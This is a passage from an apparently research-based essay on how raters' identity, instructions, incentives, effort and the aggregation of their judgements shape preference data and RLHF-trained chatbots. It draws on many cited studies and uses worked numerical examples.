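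Gonzalo's case suggests that a rater's identity matters even when there are rules to follow. As a Latin American, he probably understood that sentence better than the client did, but under the rules his reading counted as an error. He could give his own answer, which would add a "mistake" to the dataset that depended on who he was, or the client's answer, which would add the client's misunderstanding. Platform workers couldn't send comments to clients, so the client was unlikely to learn of the misunderstanding from him.

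### Experiments on the question itself

To measure how much instructions change the labels, researchers need to give similar people different instructions, not just interview them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, came close to this by keeping the definitions the same and varying only how the questions were arranged. They randomly assigned 917 American raters to five versions of a task that involved labelling 3,000 tweets. One version asked about hate speech and offensive language together. The others put the two questions on separate screens or in separate rounds, in different orders.

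Raters called 26.8% of tweets hate speech in the single-screen version, and 33.5% in the version where they went through all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. Raters were assigned to versions at random, so differences between them probably don't explain the gap. Language models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions about new tweets, but a model did no better on labels from its own version than on labels from the others. The researchers suspect that the single-screen version, which produced the fewest hate speech labels, is also the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

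Changing the question has a larger effect. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four simple invented codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. One group of participants answered factual questions about each item, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers worked out from the answers whether it broke the code. Another group read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, by under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs, although logically the results should match. Telling the first group what the judgements were about did not close the gap.

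The researchers think people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict might hurt somebody, but not when they are only describing a picture. Models trained on the factual answers learned the harsher standard. They flagged more violations than people did when judging directly, and lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been scrambled. The participants were Mechanical Turk crowdworkers applying made-up codes, but the same thing could easily happen with the reply about bladder cancer. "Does it mention a fatal disease without offering reassurance?" and "Does it break our rule against alarming people?" look like the same question, but raters may well answer yes to the first more often.

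A company's decision about whose answers to discard also matters, even when it looks like routine cleaning. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

Careful instructions can still help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a study of how to build training data for reward models, found that verified comparisons made under clear protocols improved the models on every benchmark it used. It also concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal", however good the protocol. And a better benchmark score means closer agreement with the benchmark's answer key, which may not match what users want.

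### When a model applies the rules

A company that wants its own judgement applied consistently can have a model, instead of a rater, apply its rules in many comparisons. Anthropic publishes the rules it uses in *Claude’s Constitution*, a long description of how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, which it calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), an Anthropic post that accompanied the text, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Those rankings serve the same purpose as a rater's choice between two answers, although Anthropic still pays people for preference selection.

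The people who wrote the constitution now do the judging at a distance from the user. They were a handful of Anthropic staff, together with "several Claude models" and many other contributors (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). They have more time than a rater with five minutes per task, so they can think a principle through and revise it. But they write before the user has asked anything, so they do not know that the man with blood in his urine has put off seeing a doctor for a year, or that his father died of bladder cancer. They also lose nothing if the reply goes badly.

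Some of the judgement also comes from the enormous body of text the model learned from. Coyne points out that the designers choose the principles, but the model learned from this text what a word like "harmful" covers. Its sense of the word may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. Less precise principles leave more to the model's interpretation, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes the new document as a move from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, with a few absolute bans, such as on help with bioweapons.

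Consistency is one of the main arguments for AI feedback. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, using the same 3,000 tweets that the 917 human raters had labelled. They gave seven models identical definitions and varied the set-up in twelve ways, for instance by showing the tweets one at a time or in batches of six, or by asking the model how confident it was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the typical score was 0.91 when a model repeated a task in the same set-up and 0.76 when the set-up changed. Agreement with the majority of human raters was only 0.54.

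So each model was consistent mainly with itself. On average, GPT-5.4 found hate speech in 18.6% of the tweets and the older GPT-4o-mini in 39.8%. Across all models and set-ups, the figure ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Changing the set-up shifted the models' totals about twice as much as changing the layout had shifted the human raters' totals. That comparison is rough, because the models faced some changes that the people did not, and labelling tweets is easier to standardise than ranking long answers. Still, a company that replaces raters with a model and a written text must also choose which model and set-up to use, and both choices affect the verdicts without appearing in the text.

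The other main argument is that the text is public. Anybody can read Anthropic's constitution and object to a sentence in it, which outsiders could not do with the answers OpenAI's researchers gave raters in a chat room. Publication also makes it harder for the company to blame its raters, which answers part of Coyne's worry about responsibility.

Anthropic has not been fully open, though. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training, and the company released the full constitution in January 2026. By then, people had been using a model trained on the document for weeks with no official copy to read.

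The constitution is also hard to read. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and Anthropic says it wrote the text mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the document too difficult for the public, it should have written a version that suited them. Anthropic does offer a summary, which partly answers this objection. But neither version shows a user how Claude ranked two particular replies, or gives them a way to challenge the ranking. Even when a constitution is public, the company still decides what is in it, unless it has let a representative group choose the principles.

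Professionals who write rubrics may be distant from users, but they know the subject. In Coyne's terms, a urologist who lists what a good reply about blood in the urine must contain is giving evidence about facts, so it matters little that she differs from the patient in age or nationality. But a rubric typically divides a judgement into features that a grader can tick off, as Balagopalan and colleagues did with their dress code. If model graders behave like the people in that experiment, they will find more faults in a reply than the urologist would if she read it whole. She could check this by marking a sample of replies herself, without the rubric, and comparing her marks with theirs.

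## Does it change the model if different people do the rating?

Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B to a request. In group 1, 70% of people prefer A, and in group 2, 30% do. A company draws 80% of its raters from group 1 and 20% from group 2, so A wins 62% of the comparisons (0.8 × 70% plus 0.2 × 30%). But its users are 40% group 1 and 60% group 2, so only 46% of them would choose A.

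Training then makes the mistake much larger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the raters' 62% gives A a lead of 0.49, whereas the users' 46% would have given B a lead of 0.16. If the starting model writes the two answers equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the chatbot gives A about 99% of the time at the optimum for the raters' data, compared with about 17% at the optimum for the users' choices.

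The data is off by 16 points because group 1's share of the rater pool is 40 points too high and the groups' preferences differ by 40 points (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). If the groups differed by only 5 points, the same pool would produce an error of 2 points, which matters only when two answers are nearly tied. And if 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 preferred A, most raters in any mix of the two groups would prefer A. So the harm from an unrepresentative pool depends on how much groups of people disagree about chatbot answers.

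### The same models trained on different people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They trained the same models separately on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

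The requests all concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The researchers used an "uncensored" model to write the answers because it had no safety filtering. They had it vary its stance, for example by answering as someone who believes in patriarchy, or as an empathetic person. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. When a participant rated an answer as emotionally aware, the same participant also rated it as toxic 21% of the time.

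The researchers then compared groups, holding the other characteristics constant, and found seven statistically significant differences. The last column of the table gives each one as a probability. For example, if a woman has a 50% chance of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, an otherwise similar man has a 45% chance.

| Groups compared | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Chance of a higher rating, where the comparison group's is 50% |
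|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
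| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The paper describes the first row as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but the 18% refers to odds, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Most of the gaps are between 5 and 11 points. The largest is for age, but it is based on 94 people, and the 46 participants over 60 rated helpfulness about the same as the youngest did. The researchers tested 70 differences, so three or four would have passed the significance threshold by chance even if no groups differed. Four of the seven differences are strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

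For the training experiment, Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimization to fine-tune copies of seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one copy on women's toxicity ratings and another on an equal number of men's. They did the same with ratings of emotional awareness from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers.

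The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, from 3.4 to 5.0 points.) The ratings affected only the quality that people had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not noticeably change emotional awareness.

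Changing the raters changed the models only slightly, even though the comparison was between using only one group's ratings and using only the other's. Real rater pools differ less than that. If the effect grew in proportion to the mix, a pool whose share of men was 40 percentage points too high would raise toxicity by about 0.014.

It is also unclear why the models differed. Direct preference optimization uses only which answer was rated higher, so a group that gave every answer a higher mark would not change the training. The groups may have had different tastes and ranked the answers differently. The gap could also come from the answers themselves, because each participant rated five drawn at random, so the groups' training sets contained partly different answers. The study had 138 Black participants, which leaves at most 690 ratings on each side of that comparison, and another 138 people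 might have produced a larger gap or none. Finding the same effect in seven models doesn't remove this doubt, because all seven were trained on the same ratings.

People within a group did not agree much either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on women's ratings, for example, learned from women who often disagreed with one another.

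The set-up probably made the groups look more different than they would in ordinary chatbot training. The requests were about gender, on which men and women, or liberals and conservatives, might be expected to disagree, and the researchers deliberately produced answers with opposing stances. Developers usually have raters compare answers that one model wrote in its ordinary manner. Ali and colleagues cite the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, which found far less variation in preferences among 21 leading models than among 15,000 people in five countries. If both answers take the same stance, raters who would prefer a different one cannot show it, however carefully the company has recruited them.

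### Combining the ratings

A company that recruits a varied pool of raters must still decide what to do when they disagree. In the same study, that decision had a larger effect than the choice of group. Ali and colleagues combined all the participants' toxicity ratings in five ways before training. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. Averaging the ratings of each answer lowered it by 0.229, taking the majority's rating by 0.158, and using one randomly chosen person's rating by 0.146. Training only on answers that everyone had rated alike lowered it by 0.039.

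The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. The researchers conclude that disagreement is useful information that a majority vote discards. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that keeping every rating also leaves about three times as many ratings to train on, while requiring unanimity leaves very few.

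But the result for averaging supports the researchers. An average leaves one rating per answer, as a majority vote does, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. If two people call an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the majority's rating is "harmless", while the average moves some way towards the third person's rating. That shift seems to help the model, although we can't tell from the study how much.

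The rating scale and training method also affected the results. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings, although the researchers converted the yes-or-no ratings from the five-point answers instead of asking people again. When they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that used the ratings as scores, lowered it by only 0.020.

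These comparisons all count lower toxicity as success. That is a reasonable goal for a model that insults people, but it differs from matching what a particular group of users wants. A model with a worse toxicity score would still have represented a pool of raters who didn't mind coarse language.

### Whose judgement does an AI judge reproduce?

Using GPT-4o-mini to score the models is also a problem, because its scores may be closer to some people's judgement than to others'. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models for this problem. They had each model judge how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, then compared the spread of its answers with those of real people in different groups. They took the question and the measure from Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 work on whose opinions language models reflect.

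When the models weren't told whose view to take, their answers were closest to those of White, college-educated people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, models without instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests) scored 0.089 higher against White annotators than against Black annotators. On a five-point rating scale, that gap is like moving more than a third of the answers by one step. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap was 0.047. The models matched men and women about equally well.

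GPT-4o-mini was not among the 23, but Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work in which two proprietary models were also furthest from Black annotators. This makes the racial difference in the training experiment hard to interpret. Models trained on Black participants' ratings may have become less emotionally aware, or they may have learned what Black participants regard as emotional awareness and lost points because the judge's standard was closer to that of White participants. Ali's team checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. This is reassuring about gross errors, but 50 answers are far too few to rule out a five-point bias.

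Giving the instruction-tuned models a demographic profile, to tell them whose view to take, moved their judgements towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. This shift was strongest when the models judged offensiveness, and profiles that combined two characteristics, such as race and gender, made it worse on that task. These results count against using such profiles to simulate a varied pool of raters instead of hiring one.

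One example was a Reddit comment that mocked male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. Given a woman's profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the upper half of the scale. Four people are too few to establish what women think of the comment, but these four disagreed much more than the model's prediction would suggest.

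### Groups and individuals

The differences between groups seem to conflict with a finding about individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict a person's rating of a text from their age, gender, race and education. They combined five existing datasets, which covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of conversations with AI, and contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, to predict individual ratings, using the kind of architecture that developers use for reward models.

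In one test, the model predicted ratings by people whose other ratings were already in its data. Including their demographic characteristics improved its predictions somewhat. Including only an anonymous ID number for each person improved them much more, and adding the characteristics to the ID gave no further benefit. In another test, the model had no other ratings by the people whose ratings it predicted, and the characteristics added almost nothing to what it could predict from the text alone.

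Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contrast by showing that the model had used the characteristics mainly to identify individual raters. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her early forties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her rating habits but nothing that would help it predict the ratings of another woman who fits the description.

So a rater whom a company hires to represent a group is a poor guide to that group. A 70-year-old rater may like a letter of condolence that most people of 70 would find cold. The make-up of the pool can still matter, though. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, show how a characteristic that predicts little about one person can still shift the average of a large group.

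One study treats each judgement as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how far the rater's demographic profile shifts that view, and everything particular to the individual rater. In three datasets on offensive language and unsafe conversations, most disagreement came from differences between individuals rather than between demographic groups. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

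Averaging shrinks the individual part, from a variance of σ² for one rater to σ²/n for the average of n raters, while the group's shift stays the same size. Suppose 50% of women and 45% of men call an answer toxic. Guessing from one verdict whether a man or a woman gave it would be barely better than chance. But with 2,000 verdicts from each group, chance would typically move the difference by only about 1.6 points, so a real gap of 5 points would stand out.

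Wang and colleagues found that giving models the raters' characteristics and requiring them to reason about those characteristics hardly improved predictions of individual verdicts. Balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of verdict equally, was 58.8% with the characteristics and 58.7% without. But the same information cut the squared error in predicting the average verdict of everyone who had rated a text by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

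Preference training also averages people's judgments. A reward model learns how thousands of raters split, so individual quirks largely cancel but a small lean shared by a whole group survives. The final stage of training then makes the model almost certain to give the answer that a slight majority preferred. A difference of a few points between groups therefore changes the outcome only for close pairs of answers, which are a minority. Neither study of individuals shows how many pairs are close, because their participants labelled texts instead of choosing between chatbot answers.

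Tests of InstructGPT with raters who had supplied no training data seem to be more direct evidence, and they showed little difference. But the first test, in which new raters compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, was easy to pass. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When nearly everyone prefers one answer, any pool of raters will choose it, as in the example where 80% of one group and 60% of the other liked A.

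The other test, which measured how well reward models predicted the choices of a left-out group of raters, is more demanding because it also covers close comparisons. But the researchers do not report dividing the raters by age, nationality or belief. If each group was a mixture, the test measures whether a reward model depends on particular individuals. Reward models could do well on it even if Filipino and American raters had consistently disagreed, because the training groups would have included both.

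### A mild majority and a badly affected minority

Even raters who perfectly represent the users can teach a model behaviour that leaves users worse off on average, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. This saves the majority a little time, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

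Suppose that 60 of 100 students are well off and 40 are poor. Answer A gives general advice. Answer B adds a paragraph about the grant, which makes it 1 point less useful to each well-off student and 20 points more useful to each poor student. Switching from A to B therefore loses 60 points and gains 800. But if every student votes for the answer that is more useful to them, A wins 60 to 40. The reward model then scores A higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and this gap would be the same whether the added paragraph were worth 2 points or 2,000 to each poor student.

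With two answers, this is ordinary majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. The proof applies whenever something missing from the data, which the researchers call "hidden context", influences the raters. In this example, the hidden context is family income.

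The Borda count can give a different winner from majority rule. Suppose there is also an answer C, which is only about the grant. The well-off students rank the answers A, B, C, and the poor students rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average, or Borda count, is 60%. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. Answer C gets 20%. The chatbot now learns to prefer B, although no student has changed their mind and 60% still prefer A to B.

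Including C in the comparisons helped the poor students by accident, because it let them show that B is a compromise everybody can live with. A developer who never thought of C would have got A from the same students. So the company's choice of which answers raters compare can settle a dispute between groups as surely as the choice of raters can.

This voting rule also rewards strategic answers. If the well-off students falsely rank B last, in the order A, C, B, then A keeps its 60%, C gets 50% and B falls to 40%. Raters paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but people who will use the chatbot themselves, or who want it to promote their cause, may have more.

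Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the ranking does match average usefulness when the hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way. If students vary in taste but no answer is more divisive than another, the reward model puts the answers in the right order. The ranking can go wrong when one answer matters a great deal to a few people. No method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because two populations with very different stakes can produce identical votes.

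It is also unclear whether strong feelings should count for more. The same rule that plays down a poor student's need for the grant also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views, and the researchers warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". For text that mainly affects a minority, Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from that minority. A company that does this has to decide who is affected and by how much, which the votes don't show.

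Hidden differences between raters can come from their instructions as well as their identity, and the effect of instructions is easier to measure. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models with jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time. The model trained on harmlessness did so only 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

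Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of the range, the best version scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time and was almost as good at recognising helpful ones, with 66.2% accuracy against 68.2%. In the student example, such a model might show that people are divided over A, but not that the people who dislike it are poor or what the grant is worth to them.

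### How bad is the average result?

So far the well-off students have chosen A every time, even though they hardly care. Real people are less consistent when little is at stake. Suppose the well-off students choose A only 55% of the time, because the extra paragraph barely bothers them, while the poor students choose B 99% of the time. Answer A then gets about 33% of the votes, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant. This inconsistency makes the vote totals partly reflect how strongly people feel, as well as which answer they prefer.

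Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this trace can help. In their model, each answer has a usefulness between 0 and 1 for each person. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, where an answer's score is its usefulness to that person multiplied by k, which measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At k = 5, someone for whom A is perfect and B is useless picks A 99.3% of the time. They define a method's distortion as the best average usefulness any model could achieve, divided by the average the method achieves, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is ideal.

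If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2. At k = 5 the exact bound is 2.53, so for some populations even the best method delivers no more than about 40% of the possible usefulness. This happens because the curve flattens out. Once someone picks an answer 99% of the time, it's hard to tell from the data whether it matters to them a lot or enormously.

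RLHF does worse than this limit, with a distortion of at least about k even when training can move the model any distance from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with k when training has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice. Direct preference optimization has the same problem in their analysis. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the k/2 limit by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote.

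Haghtalab co-wrote a reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning), that makes RLHF look much better. The paper traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model tends to write. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to k, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. The loss grows with the size of the mismatch, but the conference's plain-language summary of the paper calls it "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

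Developers can often avoid the mismatch. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from the supervised models, the same kind of model from which reinforcement learning started. The risk of a mismatch is greater for a developer who uses a public dataset of comparisons between another model's answers. The exponential loss is therefore a reason to collect fresh comparisons, but only a weak reason to give up RLHF.

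Both papers assume that the people who make the comparisons are a random sample of the users. If 80% of the raters come from a group that makes up 40% of the users, RLHF will do a decent job of maximising average usefulness for a population in which that group makes up 80%. The reply therefore removes much of the worry about combining the preferences of people who disagree, but it doesn't reduce the worry that the raters may not represent the users.

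A model can also do well on average and still serve some users badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, not to groups within it. The paper studies models that give different answers to different users, which chatbots with accounts can do by using custom instructions, settings and memory of earlier conversations. The college chatbot would then not have to choose between A and B for everyone. It could mention the grant to students who had said that money was tight, as long as its training data included enough comparisons from students like them.

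## What do haste, fatigue and lack of stake put into the data?

In the college chatbot example, poor students needed the money, so 99% of the time they chose the answer that mentioned the grant. A paid rater comparing the same two answers isn't applying to college, so any care they take must come from pay, checks on the work or pride in doing it well.

### What extra care earns a rater

Suppose a platform pays by the task, and a rater needs six minutes to read two answers properly but only two to skim them. At $15 an hour, the four extra minutes cost the rater $1. They earn something back only if the company checks that item and careful reading changes the result. Say 5% of items have gold labels, and careful reading raises the chance of matching one from 70% to 90%. Care then changes the result of a check on 1% of items (0.05 × 0.20), so passing a check must be worth at least $100 to the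 rater before the extra minutes pay. In general, care pays when

check rate × gain in the chance of passing × value of passing > cost of the extra time

The same four minutes could be worth much more to the tenant who asked the question, because raising the chance of recovering a $1,000 deposit by one percentage point is worth $10.

Passing a check can be worth far more than $100 to someone who would lose weeks of wages if suspended. Hourly pay also means that raters don't directly lose money by reading slowly, at least until they reach a time limit. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models the choice as a contract between a company and a rater whose effort the company can't see, and assumes that unmonitored raters will save effort by answering at random. That assumption is too pessimistic, since the Mercor worker stopped the clock and finished his tasks unpaid. But if a company's pay and checks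 favour skimming, it depends on its raters' conscience for careful work.

Hidden gold questions can give raters a reason to make an effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses a bonus for raters who do well enough on them. In ordinary statistical testing, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of checked items, n. The paper proves that when raters adjust their effort to the test, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 checked items to 400 cuts it by little more than half. It recommends gold questions that have a near-certain answer and look like all the others. In experiments with preference data, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular option.

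This remedy works only when the correct choice is certain. In close comparisons it isn't, and a rater who finds two responses hard to separate can guess that nobody will check the choice. A company could check raters against their colleagues instead, but that rewards whatever choice the colleagues are likely to make. If most of them favour the longer response without reading it, a rater who reads it and disagrees will look careless.

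### Choices without consequences

Economists have a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for something without charging them for it. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* combined 462 observations from 87 valuation studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. Researchers don't agree on the cause. One explanation in the two-part review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) is that respondents have little reason to be truthful, consider their budget or think hard, because their answers leave them no better or worse off.

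Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, used economic theory to work out when answers to preference questions are informative. Respondents must believe that their answers might influence a decision and must care about the result. When those conditions fail, the theory makes no prediction about what people will say. *Truth in Consequentiality* tested this in a field experiment whose choices ranged from financially binding to having no direct financial consequences. Respondents could answer truthfully even in a survey, provided they thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

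Raters' choices influence models, but many raters don't know which model they are working on or whether their choices will train it, and few will be affected by the particular answer they approve. So they often have less reason to think hard than a resident answering a survey about a local park. The factor of two doesn't carry over to raters, because it concerns sums of money and nobody asks them to name a price. Vendors can't count on fixing the problem by telling raters that their work matters. The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* describes the evidence on such reassurances as "mixed and inconclusive".

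### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Low effort affects a model differently depending on what raters do instead of reading the answers. Suppose careful raters pick the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time. The table shows what happens if half the raters stop being careful. The last column assumes that the starting model writes both answers equally often, that the penalty strength β is 0.1 and that training reaches its optimum.

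| Rater pool | Share choosing the accurate answer | Learned gap | How often the trained model gives the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 | Over 99.9% |
| Half careful, half clicking at random | 65% | 0.62 | 99.8% |
| Half careful, half picking the longer, inaccurate answer 90% of the time | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

As long as some raters still read, random clicking shrinks the gap without reversing it, but a majority vote needs almost six times as many ratings to be equally reliable. A shared shortcut can reverse the order, and does so here once 43% of raters use it. Collecting more ratings from the same pool then makes the company more certain of the wrong answer.

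The same hurried rater can make both random and systematic errors. Suppose hurried raters notice an answer's tone but not its accuracy. When both answers are equally friendly, they choose at random and do little harm. But suppose the accurate answer is curt and the inaccurate one is friendly. If friendliness is worth 1 point to all raters and accuracy is worth 1.39 points to careful raters only, careful raters choose the accurate answer 60% of the time and hurried ones 27%. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the accurate answer gets 43% of the votes and loses. A company that tested its raters only on pairs with similar tone would conclude that their errors were random.

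*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' mouse movements to record how they read two answers while comparing them. The raters re-read an answer in about half of the trials, usually the one they went on to choose, and rarely went back to the prompt. A rater who doesn't go back to the prompt may easily miss that a fluent answer leaves part of it unanswered, though the study doesn't show how often that happened.

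Time spent is a poor measure of care. In that study, re-reading was associated with higher agreement between raters, but long reading times were associated with lower agreement, perhaps because hard comparisons take longer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggestions from an AI system, some of which contained planted errors. Those who spent more time overall were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also changed more suggestions that were already correct. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covered legal work, people took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two answers and 4.7 minutes to score with a rubric, yet the comparisons were better at identifying the answers that the researchers had designed to be good. Part of that advantage may come from a preference for length, because the better answers also tended to be longer.

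None of these studies randomly assigned raters different time limits for the same task, so they can't show how much a tighter limit reduces accuracy.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

A rater can also read carefully and still have no view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues apply six decades of survey research to this problem. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers. People give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people build on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and from measurement artifacts, which come from confusion about the task. A genuine preference should stay the same over time and when the wording changes.

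Researchers looked for ratings that changed over time in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person scored the identical reply to the identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. Another was asked to rate a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and gave it 87, then 54; the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view.

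These figures don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes, because the researchers examined only ratings that had changed. They also inferred the cause largely from the content, classifying all 18 cases involving generic content as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. But PRISM's participants saw several models' replies side by side at the start of a conversation, and they might reasonably have given a greeting 50 when it appeared beside a warmer one. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is overall. The rate among similar pairs in PRISM is 20% in the paper's main table, but 55% in a robustness check that counts many more pairs.

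The test of wording used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately chosen to be borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

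On average, people rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the second, so the wording had pushed many of them in the same direction. Averaging over more raters would not remove this effect. The evidence is limited to three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher judged equivalent. A pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives produced large differences in only 5% of cases, so unfamiliar technical language may account for much of the instability.

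### Does filtering remove honest uncertainty?

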